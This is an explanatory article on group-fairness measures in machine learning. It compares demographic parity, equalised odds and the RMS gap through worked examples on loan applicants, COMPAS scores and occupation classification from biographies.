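# Choosing a group-fairness measure to optimise when none is specified: demographic parity, equalised odds and the RMS gap

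## What a group-fairness gap measures

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such models disadvantage people because of sex, race, age or another protected attribute. Much of the practical work in this field relies on group measures, which compare one rate, such as the share of applicants the model approves, between groups. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates.

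*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed a different notion, individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a causal notion, under which a person should get the same decision as they would if they belonged to a different group. Group measures are more common in practice. One reason, according to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), is that anyone with the decisions and the group memberships can start computing them, whereas individual fairness first needs an agreed measure of how similar two people are.

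Developers often have to pick the rate themselves because the requirement they receive doesn't specify one. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a requirement that loan-approval software treat all applicants fairly, whatever their finances look like. Nobody can verify this, the paper notes, because fair treatment could concern approval rates, false positives or something else. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports unclear definitions, patchy documentation and teams that put fairness behind deadlines, based on interviews with 26 practitioners. Regulation doesn't necessarily settle the choice either. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen et al., 2026) describes US lenders who felt obliged to test their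 models for discrimination but had no concrete guidance on which metric to use.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most of these models produce a score, and someone then picks a threshold above which the score becomes a positive decision. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses the example of body mass index. This score is weight divided by height squared, and a threshold of 30 turns it into a prediction of diabetes, though not a very accurate one. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10. Hilde Weerts's online tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* counts 5 and above as positive.

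A group-fairness gap depends on both the model's score and the threshold applied to it. If a lender lowers the threshold, the model approves more of the people who would repay and more of those who wouldn't, while raising it reduces both shares. The same score can therefore have a large gap at one threshold and a small one at another. The gaps are zero when the model selects everybody or nobody, so a zero gap doesn't mean a model is good.

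The true label is the recorded outcome that the model's builders wanted to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or a new employee did the job well. It is called "true" only because the model's output is compared with it. The record can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that uses arrest records to predict crime. A negative label there means that the police never arrested the person, who may still have committed a crime, and police make more arrests where they patrol more.

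The protected attribute defines the groups, but it needn't be an input to the model, and leaving it out guarantees very little. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that many features, each only weakly correlated with sex, can together predict it accurately, so a model that isn't given sex may behave much as if it were. Measuring the gap does require knowing each person's group, or at least estimating it.

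### Four counts and four rates

Suppose 2,000 people apply for something, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200. Being qualified could mean that an applicant would repay a loan or could do a job; the arithmetic is the same. A developer runs Model 1 on all 2,000 applicants and tabulates its decisions against their true labels in a confusion table.

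| Group | True label | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Qualified | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| A | Unqualified | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| B | Qualified | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| B | Unqualified | 160 | 640 | 800 |

Each cell has a standard name. Qualified people the model selects are true positives, and those it rejects are false negatives. Unqualified people it selects are false positives, and those it rejects are true negatives.

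These counts give four rates. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, and it doesn't depend on the model. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, qualified or not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's qualified members whom the model selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified members whom the model selects. The first two rates divide by everyone in the group, while the TPR divides by the qualified only and the FPR by the unqualified only. Confusion about fairness measures often comes from mixing up these denominators.

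| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Selection rate | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 320 / 1,000 = 0.32 | 0.18 |
| TPR | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 160 / 200 = 0.80 | 0 |
| FPR | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 160 / 800 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | 0 |

Accuracy, in the last row, is the share of all decisions that match the true label.

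The gap column holds the absolute difference between the two groups. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) defines its fairness score the same way. Some analysts prefer a ratio, which for Model 1's selection rates is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. With three or more groups, the usual convention is to report the largest difference. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used open-source toolkit Fairlearn, subtracts the lowest group's selection rate from the highest group's. Weerts applies this to an invented hiring dataset in *Group Fairness Metrics*. The model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants, so the gap is 0.12. The same model has a gap of 0.17 in TPR and only 0.03 in FPR.

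### Even on one rate, uneven on another

Model 1 has the same TPR and FPR in both groups. A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group, an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance, and the model is equally accurate for both groups. But it selects half of group A and less than a third of group B. A developer told to achieve demographic parity (equal selection rates) would have to reject Model 1, while one told to achieve equalised odds (equal TPRs and equal FPRs) could deploy it. A developer told only to make the model "fair" can't tell from the table which to do.

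The two results fit together because a group's selection rate is a weighted average of its TPR and its FPR, with the base rate supplying the weights:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 for group A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for group B. Qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and so do unqualified people, but group B has a larger share of unqualified people, so more of its members face the lower chance. Unequal group sizes don't change this. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank with 6,000 established applicants, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 younger ones, a tenth of whom do. One of the paper's classifiers has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups, and it selects 43% of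 the established applicants and 34% of the younger ones.

A selection-rate gap can also change even if the model doesn't. Suppose that next year 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants are qualified, and Model 1 still selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. Group B's selection rate rises to 0.38 and the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12, while the TPR and FPR gaps remain zero. Someone who monitors only selection rates could easily mistake the smaller gap for an improvement in the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) deals with this kind of change, in which base rates shift differently across groups between training and use.

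### Reading a gap

Gaps from two sources may not be comparable if the sources define "positive" differently. For Model 1, the positive decision is the one that applicants want, so a false positive is an unqualified applicant who is selected. Lenders often build models to predict default instead, and then a false positive is a good borrower whom the model flags as a risk. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion. The choice also affects the size of some gaps. If Model 1 flagged people for rejection instead of selecting them, it would flag 50% of group A and 68% of group B. The difference would still be 0.18, but the ratio would be 0.74 instead of 0.64.

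Equal rates can also correspond to quite different numbers of people. Model 1 rejects 100 qualified applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and it accepts 100 unqualified applicants from A and 160 from B, yet both gaps are zero. A large gap does not by itself show that something is wrong. Weerts treats the disparity in the hiring data as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of unfairness.

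A gap computed on a test set also depends on chance. It is an estimate, and for small groups it can be a very poor one. In the COMPAS data that Weerts analyses, the tool scores 73% of Native American defendants at 5 or above and 20% of those in the category "Other", a gap of 0.52. But the data include only 11 Native American defendants. Weerts bootstraps the gap, recomputing it on 100 random resamples of the records, and gets a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.82. The two largest groups, 3,175 African-American and 2,103 white defendants, have rates of 58% and 33%, each with an interval only three or four percentage points wide.

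Even Model 1's figures are subject to sampling error if the 2,000 applicants are a sample from a larger pool. The TPR gap is based on just 500 qualified people from A and 200 from B, so its standard error is a little over 0.03. A model with no real TPR gap would show one of 0.05 or more in roughly one sample in seven. The selection rates are based on all 1,000 people in each group, so their gap has a smaller standard error, about 0.02, and a gap of 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to the common practice of comparing a single gap with a fixed cut-off, because it ignores sampling error and so raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size, with an explicit zone in which there are too few data to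 draw a conclusion.

Finally, the rates need different data. Anyone with the decisions and group memberships can compute selection rates, but the TPR and FPR also require true labels. Bargh and colleagues note that reliable labels are often missing in practice. In lending, for example, a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose the operator of Model 1 learned the outcome only for the people it selected. It would know that 400 of the 500 selected from group A and 160 of the 320 selected from group B were qualified, but not whether any of the other 1,180 applicants were. It could report the selection rates and the share of selected people who were qualified, 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B. It could not work out the TPR or FPR for either group, so it would not know that the gaps in both are zero.

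## Demographic parity and equalised odds: what each one requires

The formal definitions of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds use three variables. Ŷ is the model's decision (1 if it selects the person, 0 if it rejects them), Y is the true label (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified) and G is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model selects a randomly chosen member of group A, where the vertical bar means "given that".

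### The definitions

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

When demographic parity holds, the people selected have the same mix of groups as the applicants. Bargh and colleagues prove that demographic parity is equivalent to a condition of this kind, which they call demographic population representativity. Model 1 fails it because group B makes up half of the 2,000 applicants but only 39% of the people selected (320 of 820). *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names for demographic parity: statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and "group fairness", which elsewhere means the whole family of measures.

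*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces a condition similar to demographic parity to a 1971 article by Darlington on educational and employment tests, which briefly considered requiring zero correlation between test scores and group membership. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) gives an early machine-learning version, in which the goal is an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Dwork and colleagues added a tolerance, so that a model satisfies parity "up to" some bias ε. Audits usually need a tolerance because real selection rates almost never match exactly.

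Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

Equalised odds requires this and the same FPR as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the terms equalised odds and equal opportunity. Equalised odds allows the decision to be correlated with the group only through the true label. Once you know whether an applicant is qualified, learning their group tells you nothing more about their chance of selection. Equal opportunity requires this only for qualified people. For a lender, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, but the chances of people who would default can differ between groups.

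Others described these conditions before Hardt and colleagues did. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Cole defined a fair test by equal TPRs in 1973, and Petersen and Novick described the equivalent of equalised odds in 1976 but did not recommend it.

Equal opportunity protects people whose true label is positive, so its meaning depends on which outcome is labelled positive. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study decisions to detain defendants before trial, where the "positive" decision is detention, which defendants want to avoid. They therefore use the FPR, and define predictive equality as equal detention rates across groups among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released.

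All of these definitions extend easily from two groups to several. Handling several protected attributes at once, such as sex and race together, takes extra design work. Bian and You (2025) note this for 15 of the 20 measures they tabulate in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

### Conditional demographic parity

Demographic parity treats every difference in selection rates as a violation, even one that comes from something most people would accept as a reason. Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike on a permitted factor W:

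P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, W = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, W = w), for every value w

*Group Fairness Metrics* credits the idea to Kamiran and colleagues and illustrates it with pay. Suppose women earn less than men on average and work fewer hours. Equalising average income would mean paying women more per hour. Conditioning on hours would instead equalise income between men and women who work similar hours.

The best-known example is university admissions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two programmes. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other admits 20%, and each admits men and women at the same rate. If 80 of the men apply to the easier programme and 80 of the women to the harder one, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. The demographic parity gap is 0.24, but the gap within each programme is zero. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the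 department a student applies to as an example of a legitimate factor to condition on.

Something similar happened at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall even though women generally did at least as well within individual programmes. Women had applied more often to the competitive ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Equalising Berkeley's overall rates would have meant holding men to a tougher standard than women in the same programme. Counterfactual fairness has the same problem, at least in a simple causal model of the case with no hidden common causes. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that any counterfactually fair admissions process in such a model also satisfies demographic parity, so a gap in the overall rates would rule out both.

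Conditional demographic parity is difficult to apply because its formula doesn't specify which variables belong in W. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the requirement disappears if the decision-maker may condition on every variable. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that earlier work leaves the choice of variables to law or domain knowledge, and warns that these variables can encode past unfairness. For example, prior convictions look like a reasonable factor for a bail decision, but they depend partly on where police make arrests.

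Conditioning on a variable such as test score doesn't always explain a gap in selection rates, and it leaves fewer people in each group being compared. In the invented hiring dataset in *Group Fairness Metrics*, the overall gap is 0.12. It is only 0.04 among applicants with the lowest test score, but 0.19 among those with the middle score and 0.33 among those with the highest, so test scores don't account for the disparity. The top band includes only 22 non-binary applicants, though, which makes the 0.33 figure unreliable.

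If the permitted factor W were the true label, conditional demographic parity would be the same as equalised odds. In practice, the decision-maker can usually observe a permitted factor when making the decision, whereas the true label becomes known later or not at all.

### The ROC curve

A decision-maker who has a score still has to choose thresholds, usually with the help of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A group's ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the model selects nobody, to (1, 1), where it is so low that the model selects everybody. The curve rises steeply towards the top left corner if the score separates qualified from unqualified people well, and follows the diagonal, where the TPR equals the FPR, if the score is no better than guessing.

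Each group has its own ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires the groups' operating points to be at the same height, and equalised odds requires them to be the same point. Demographic parity is harder to see on the plot, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate as well as its operating point.

Suppose that Model 1's score gives both groups the same FPR and TPR at every threshold. The current threshold gives an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8, and a lower threshold gives an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR of 0.9.

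### Group-specific thresholds

To achieve demographic parity with this score, the developer can use a different threshold for each group. At the current threshold, the model selects 500 people from group A. If the developer moves only group B to the lower threshold, the model selects 180 of B's 200 qualified applicants and 320 of its 800 unqualified ones, also 500 in total. Both selection rates are now 0.50. But the TPR is 0.80 in group A and 0.90 in group B, and the FPR is 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B, so equalised odds no longer holds. The developer could also raise group A's threshold, or move both.

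Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that thresholds like these are the best way to meet the constraint, assuming that the score is an accurate probability, each correct positive decision brings a fixed benefit and every positive decision has a fixed cost. With no fairness constraint, the best rule is a single threshold for everybody. Under demographic parity it is one threshold per group, because the rule must select the same share of each group and does best by taking the highest scorers in each. Under conditional demographic parity it is one threshold for each combination of group and permitted factor. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) reports that requiring only equal TPRs or only equal FPRs also leads to group-specific thresholds.

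The same approach works for equal opportunity. The developer picks a target TPR and finds the threshold in each group that achieves it. Suppose the score works less well for group B. Group A's curve is as before, but group B's passes through (0.15, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8). To match group A's TPR of 0.8, the developer has to lower B's threshold until B's FPR reaches 0.4. The model then selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from A, and 160 qualified and 320 unqualified people from B. Equal opportunity holds, but the groups' FPRs differ by 0.2.

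### Equalised odds when the curves differ

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If the groups' ROC curves cross, the developer can set each group's threshold to reach the crossing point, though the balance of errors there may be poor. If the curves coincide, the developer can choose any point on them, using different thresholds for each group where needed. But the curves may meet only at the ends, where the model selects nobody or everybody.

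Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising between two thresholds for a group. The model selects everyone above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one and selects at random from those in between. This can reach any point between the group's ROC curve and the diagonal, so the developer can bring the better-predicted group down to a point on the other group's curve.

In the example, group A currently has an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8, and group B's curve passes through an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.6. The developer can set B's threshold at that point and give each group A applicant above A's current threshold a three in four chance of selection. A's TPR then falls to 0.6 and its FPR to 0.15, so the two groups match on both rates. The model now selects 300 qualified and 75 unqualified people from A, and 120 of each from B. A stricter threshold for A could also have cut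 its TPR to 0.6, but its FPR would then have been lower than B's.

Compared with using A's threshold without a lottery, this rule rejects 100 more qualified people from group A and helps nobody in group B. Hardt and colleagues accept that an equalised odds model has to classify every group as poorly as the group it predicts worst. They see this as an advantage because the lender bears the cost and can reduce it by collecting better data on that group.

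*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) is more critical. It defines a model as cherry-picking if it sometimes selects a person over someone in the same group who is more likely to be qualified. The lottery does this whenever a strong applicant loses and a weaker one wins. Unless the groups' ROC curves cross, every useful model that satisfies equalised odds has to cherry-pick, a result Favier and Calders credit to Hardt and colleagues. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can be satisfied without cherry-picking, because group thresholds always select the highest scorers in each group. Equalised odds can therefore require some of the careless within-group selection that demographic parity is usually criticised for permitting.

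### What the constraints cost in two datasets

Hardt and colleagues compare the rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, white, Hispanic and black groups. They count as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assume that a loan is profitable if the chance of default is below 18%. With a single threshold for everyone, black non-defaulters are much less likely than white non-defaulters to qualify for a loan. Under demographic parity, they are more likely to qualify. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of what it could earn with no fairness constraint.

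| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all groups | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with a rule that detains 30% of them. A single risk threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. They estimate that, compared with this threshold, violent crime by released defendants would be 9% higher under demographic parity, 7% higher under equal false positive rates, and 4% higher under conditional demographic parity with the number of prior convictions as the permitted factor.

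Demographic parity causes the largest loss of any constraint in both studies. The sizes of the losses are specific to these datasets. Both studies calculate them from recorded defaults or arrests, so the estimates are only as reliable as those records.

### Three hard cases

The table applies three decision rules to the 2,000 applicants. The perfect predictor selects exactly the qualified people. The coin flip ignores the applications and selects each person with a 50% chance, and the table shows its expected results. The lazy selector uses Model 1 for group A but picks 500 people at random from group B.

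| Rule | Group | Qualified selected | Unqualified selected | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | A | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor | B | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coin flip | A | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip | B | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lazy selector | A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
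| Lazy selector | B | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The perfect predictor meets equalised odds but has a demographic parity gap of 0.30, equal to the gap in base rates. To close it, the developer would have to reject 300 qualified people from group A, accept 300 unqualified people from group B, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, because a predictor that matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Their argument assumes that the labels can be trusted, and *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes them untrustworthy.

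Deciding applications by coin flip satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but it is useless. The coin flip sits in the middle of the ROC diagonal, and any other lottery that ignores the applications would also satisfy both definitions. In practice, developers therefore use the definitions as constraints while also aiming for accuracy.

The lazy selector meets demographic parity but fails equalised odds, with a gap of 0.30 in both TPR and FPR. Four in five of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with one in five from group B. Dwork and colleagues call the malicious version a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against hiring more of them. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) extends the term to random and careless selection. Dwork and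 colleagues also describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that such uneven selection can happen unintentionally, just because the developer has little training data on one group.

Dwork and colleagues give an example of a well-meaning recruiter hiring from two groups. The most talented students go into engineering in one group and into finance in the other. If the recruiter doesn't know this and looks for finance graduates, they may hire equal shares of both groups but get the most talented students from only one. Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for smaller groups within it.

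Checking equalised odds would expose the lazy selector, but only if someone learns which rejected applicants were qualified. An auditor with only the selection rates would see a rate of 0.50 for both groups and find nothing wrong.

Neither definition depends on how the model reaches its decisions, which limits what either can detect. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary lenders. One uses applicants' financial records and a proxy for their group, such as the languages they speak at home. The other uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines who can repay. Many people would object only to the first lender. But the scores, labels and groups have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so any measure computed from those three things must give both lenders the same result.

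### One threshold or all of them

A demographic parity gap describes decisions at a particular threshold, so it can be zero at one threshold and large at another. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example with four people. Two from one group score 0.35 and 0.55, and two from another score 0.45 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the model selects one person from each group, so the gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, it selects only the person who scored 0.65, so the gap is 0.5.

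Thresholds change in practice. Han and colleagues mention colleges, whose numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year, and doctors who adjust a diagnostic cut-off based on a patient's family history. A model that passed its fairness test at the old threshold may fail at the new one.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by comparing the groups' average scores, but averages can also mislead. In another of the paper's examples, one group has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero, yet a threshold of 0.45 would select everyone in the second group and only one of the five people in the first.

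Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a neural network on US census data to predict employment, with a penalty for differences between men's and women's average scores. The averages ended up almost equal, but the distributions of scores were still visibly different.

Han and colleagues propose two measures that compare the whole distributions. The area between cumulative density function curves (ABCC) compares the share of each group that scores below each possible threshold. The difference between these shares is the demographic parity gap at that threshold, so for scores between 0 and 1 the ABCC is the average gap over all thresholds. It is 0.10 in the four-person example and 0.16 in the example with equal averages. The area between probability density function curves (ABPC) compares how common each score is in the two groups. If either measure is zero, the groups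 have the same distribution of scores, and demographic parity holds at any threshold applied to both. When they used these measures to reassess existing methods for training fair models, they found a stronger tension between fairness and accuracy than with the usual gap.

These measures are most useful when nobody knows yet what the threshold will be. If a lender always uses a cut-off of 620, only the gap at 620 affects its applicants, and an average over all thresholds includes many it will never use. The measures also describe the score, not the decisions. With separate thresholds for groups A and B, Model 1's decisions satisfy demographic parity exactly, but its ABCC is well above zero.

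A score can satisfy demographic parity at every threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a method by Feldman and colleagues that does this by replacing each person's score with their percentile within their own group. A black defendant who is riskier than 90% of black defendants then gets the same score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants.

Equalised odds has a similar threshold-free version. It requires qualified people to have the same distribution of scores in every group, and unqualified people to have the same distribution in every group. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies this, so do the decisions made by applying any threshold to it. Model 1's score satisfies equalised odds at both thresholds above, where the TPR and FPR gaps are zero. Its demographic parity gap is 0.18 at the current threshold and 0.15 if both groups move to the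 lower one.

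## The RMS gap and other ways to turn many gaps into one number

Model 1 sorts applicants into two classes, qualified and unqualified, so it has one TPR gap and one FPR gap. A model that sorts people into many classes has a TPR gap for each class. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that researchers still use to study this situation. It contains 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations, collected by searching an archive of web pages for lines that begin with a person's name and then state an occupation. Each person's gender is inferred from the pronouns in the biography, and the only categories are man and woman. A model predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, as a recruiter's software might when it looks for candidates online.

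The TPR for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom the model classifies correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, which uses only the set of words in a biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 0.165. It also has a gap for each of the other 27 occupations. A developer comparing two classifiers or setting a target for one usually wants a single number.

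### Mean, maximum and root mean square

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, condense the gaps into the RMS gap:

RMS gap = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_K²) / K]

Here K is the number of classes and g₁ to g_K are their TPR gaps. Romanov and colleagues chose this over a plain average of the absolute gaps because they were more interested in reducing large gaps, and squaring gives large gaps more influence. Cutting a gap from 0.30 to 0.20 reduces the sum of squares by 0.05, while cutting one from 0.10 to zero reduces it by only 0.01. Both changes would lower the plain average by the same amount.

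The table shows four invented classifiers with 28 occupations each. All of them have the same RMS gap.

| Gaps | Mean | RMS | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.28, the other 27 zero | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.280 |
| Seven of 0.106, the other 21 zero | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| Fourteen of 0.075, the other 14 zero | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.075 |
| All 28 equal to 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The first classifier fails badly in one occupation, while the last is slightly uneven everywhere. The first has the lowest mean gap but the highest maximum gap. The RMS gap always lies between the mean and the maximum, and it equals the mean only if all the gaps are the same size. The maximum can be up to √K times the RMS gap, or about 5.3 times for 28 classes. So an RMS gap of 0.053 guarantees only that no occupation has a gap above about 0.28.

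Romanov and colleagues therefore also report the largest gap, for what they call worst-case analyses. With two classes, the RMS and the maximum together determine the sizes of both gaps. One of their tasks is to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Before any attempt to reduce bias, their classifier had an RMS gap of 0.299 between the sexes and a maximum of 0.303, so the gap was about 0.30 in both classes. Between white and non-white people, the RMS gap was 0.120 and the maximum was 0.148, which implies gaps of roughly 0.15 in one class and 0.08 in the other. With 28 classes, the RMS and the maximum are not enough to work out the individual gaps.

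The RMS gap also depends on how the developer divides people into classes. De-Arteaga and colleagues merged economics professors and other specialised professors into one occupation, "professor". If they had kept dozens of kinds of professor separate, and the classifier had treated men and women equally in each, the extra zeros would have lowered the RMS gap without changing the gap for surgeons.

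### Direction and class size

Squaring removes the sign of each gap, so the RMS gap doesn't show which group does worse. A classifier that misses more women in all 28 occupations can have the same RMS gap as one that misses more women in 14 and more men in the other 14.

The signs of the gaps matter a great deal in the biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the men's TPR from the women's, and the gap tended to be negative in occupations with few women and positive in occupations with few men. For the word-based classifier, the correlation between the gap and an occupation's share of women was 0.85. Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" before training shrank the gaps and left accuracy about the same, but the correlation was still 0.74.

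This pattern makes existing imbalances worse. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier recognises, because it misses a larger share of the women than of the men. A recruiter who contacted only the recognised surgeons would start with a pool that is more male than the profession. If every gap had the opposite sign, the pool would be more balanced than the profession, but the RMS gap would be the same.

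Gaps with opposite signs can also cancel if someone compares the sexes across all occupations at once. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) trained a classifier on the same biographies and measured an overall TPR of 80.6% for women and 78.7% for men, but an RMS gap of 15.7 points. The RMS gap can similarly hide gaps that widen in individual occupations when a developer uses it to track changes. In the same study, it fell under each of four methods for reducing bias, while the gap widened in 14% to 39% of occupations.

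The RMS gap weights every class equally, however many people belong to it. The biographies include 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. If half of each were women, a TPR gap of 0.1 against women would mean about 5,900 extra misses among female professors and 70 among female rappers, but the two gaps would contribute equally to the RMS.

A good argument for equal weights is that someone looking for work as a surgeon gains nothing from a classifier that is fair to professors, and if developers weighted the classes by size, professors alone would get 30% of the weight. But a developer who wants to know how many people the gaps affect also needs a size-weighted figure. Rare classes also have the least reliable gaps, and equal weighting does not reduce the effect of their random error on the total.

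### What a zero RMS gap means

With two classes, the RMS gap is a measure of equalised odds. The TPR of the negative class is the share of unqualified people whom the model rejects, which is one minus the FPR. The gap in this share is therefore the same size as the FPR gap, and the formula becomes:

RMS gap = √[(TPR gap² + FPR gap²) / 2]

This is zero only if both gaps are zero. The table applies it to four of the decision rules for the 2,000 applicants.

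| Rule | TPR gap | FPR gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower threshold for group B, to equalise selection rates | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.158 |
| Equal TPRs with a score that works less well for group B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| Lazy selector | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

The third rule satisfies equal opportunity in Hardt and colleagues' original sense, which concerns only the qualified, but its RMS gap isn't zero.

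A zero RMS gap guarantees equalised odds when there are two classes, but not when there are more. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 female nurses and 80 of 100 male nurses. It labels the other 20 women as dietitians and the other 20 men as surgeons. The TPR gap for nurses is zero, and if the classifier treats men and women identically in every other occupation, so is the RMS gap. But equalised odds requires each possible label to be equally likely for men and women with the same true occupation. The classifier violates this because it labels 20% of male nurses, but no female nurses, as surgeons.

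The RMS gap misses this because it compares only correct assignments. A classifier with K classes has K TPRs per group, but describing how it assigns people from each true class takes K × (K − 1) independent numbers per group. With two classes, both counts are two. With 28 classes, there are 28 TPRs but 756 such numbers, so the RMS gap leaves most of the possible differences unchecked.

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the gendered words (so that "she" became "he") and ran the classifiers again. The word-based classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of biographies. Among people whose occupation it got right only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% of female rappers as models, 8.5% of female pastors as teachers and 7.1% of male paralegals as attorneys. These errors lead to different jobs, with different pay and status, but a TPR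 counts them all as misses.

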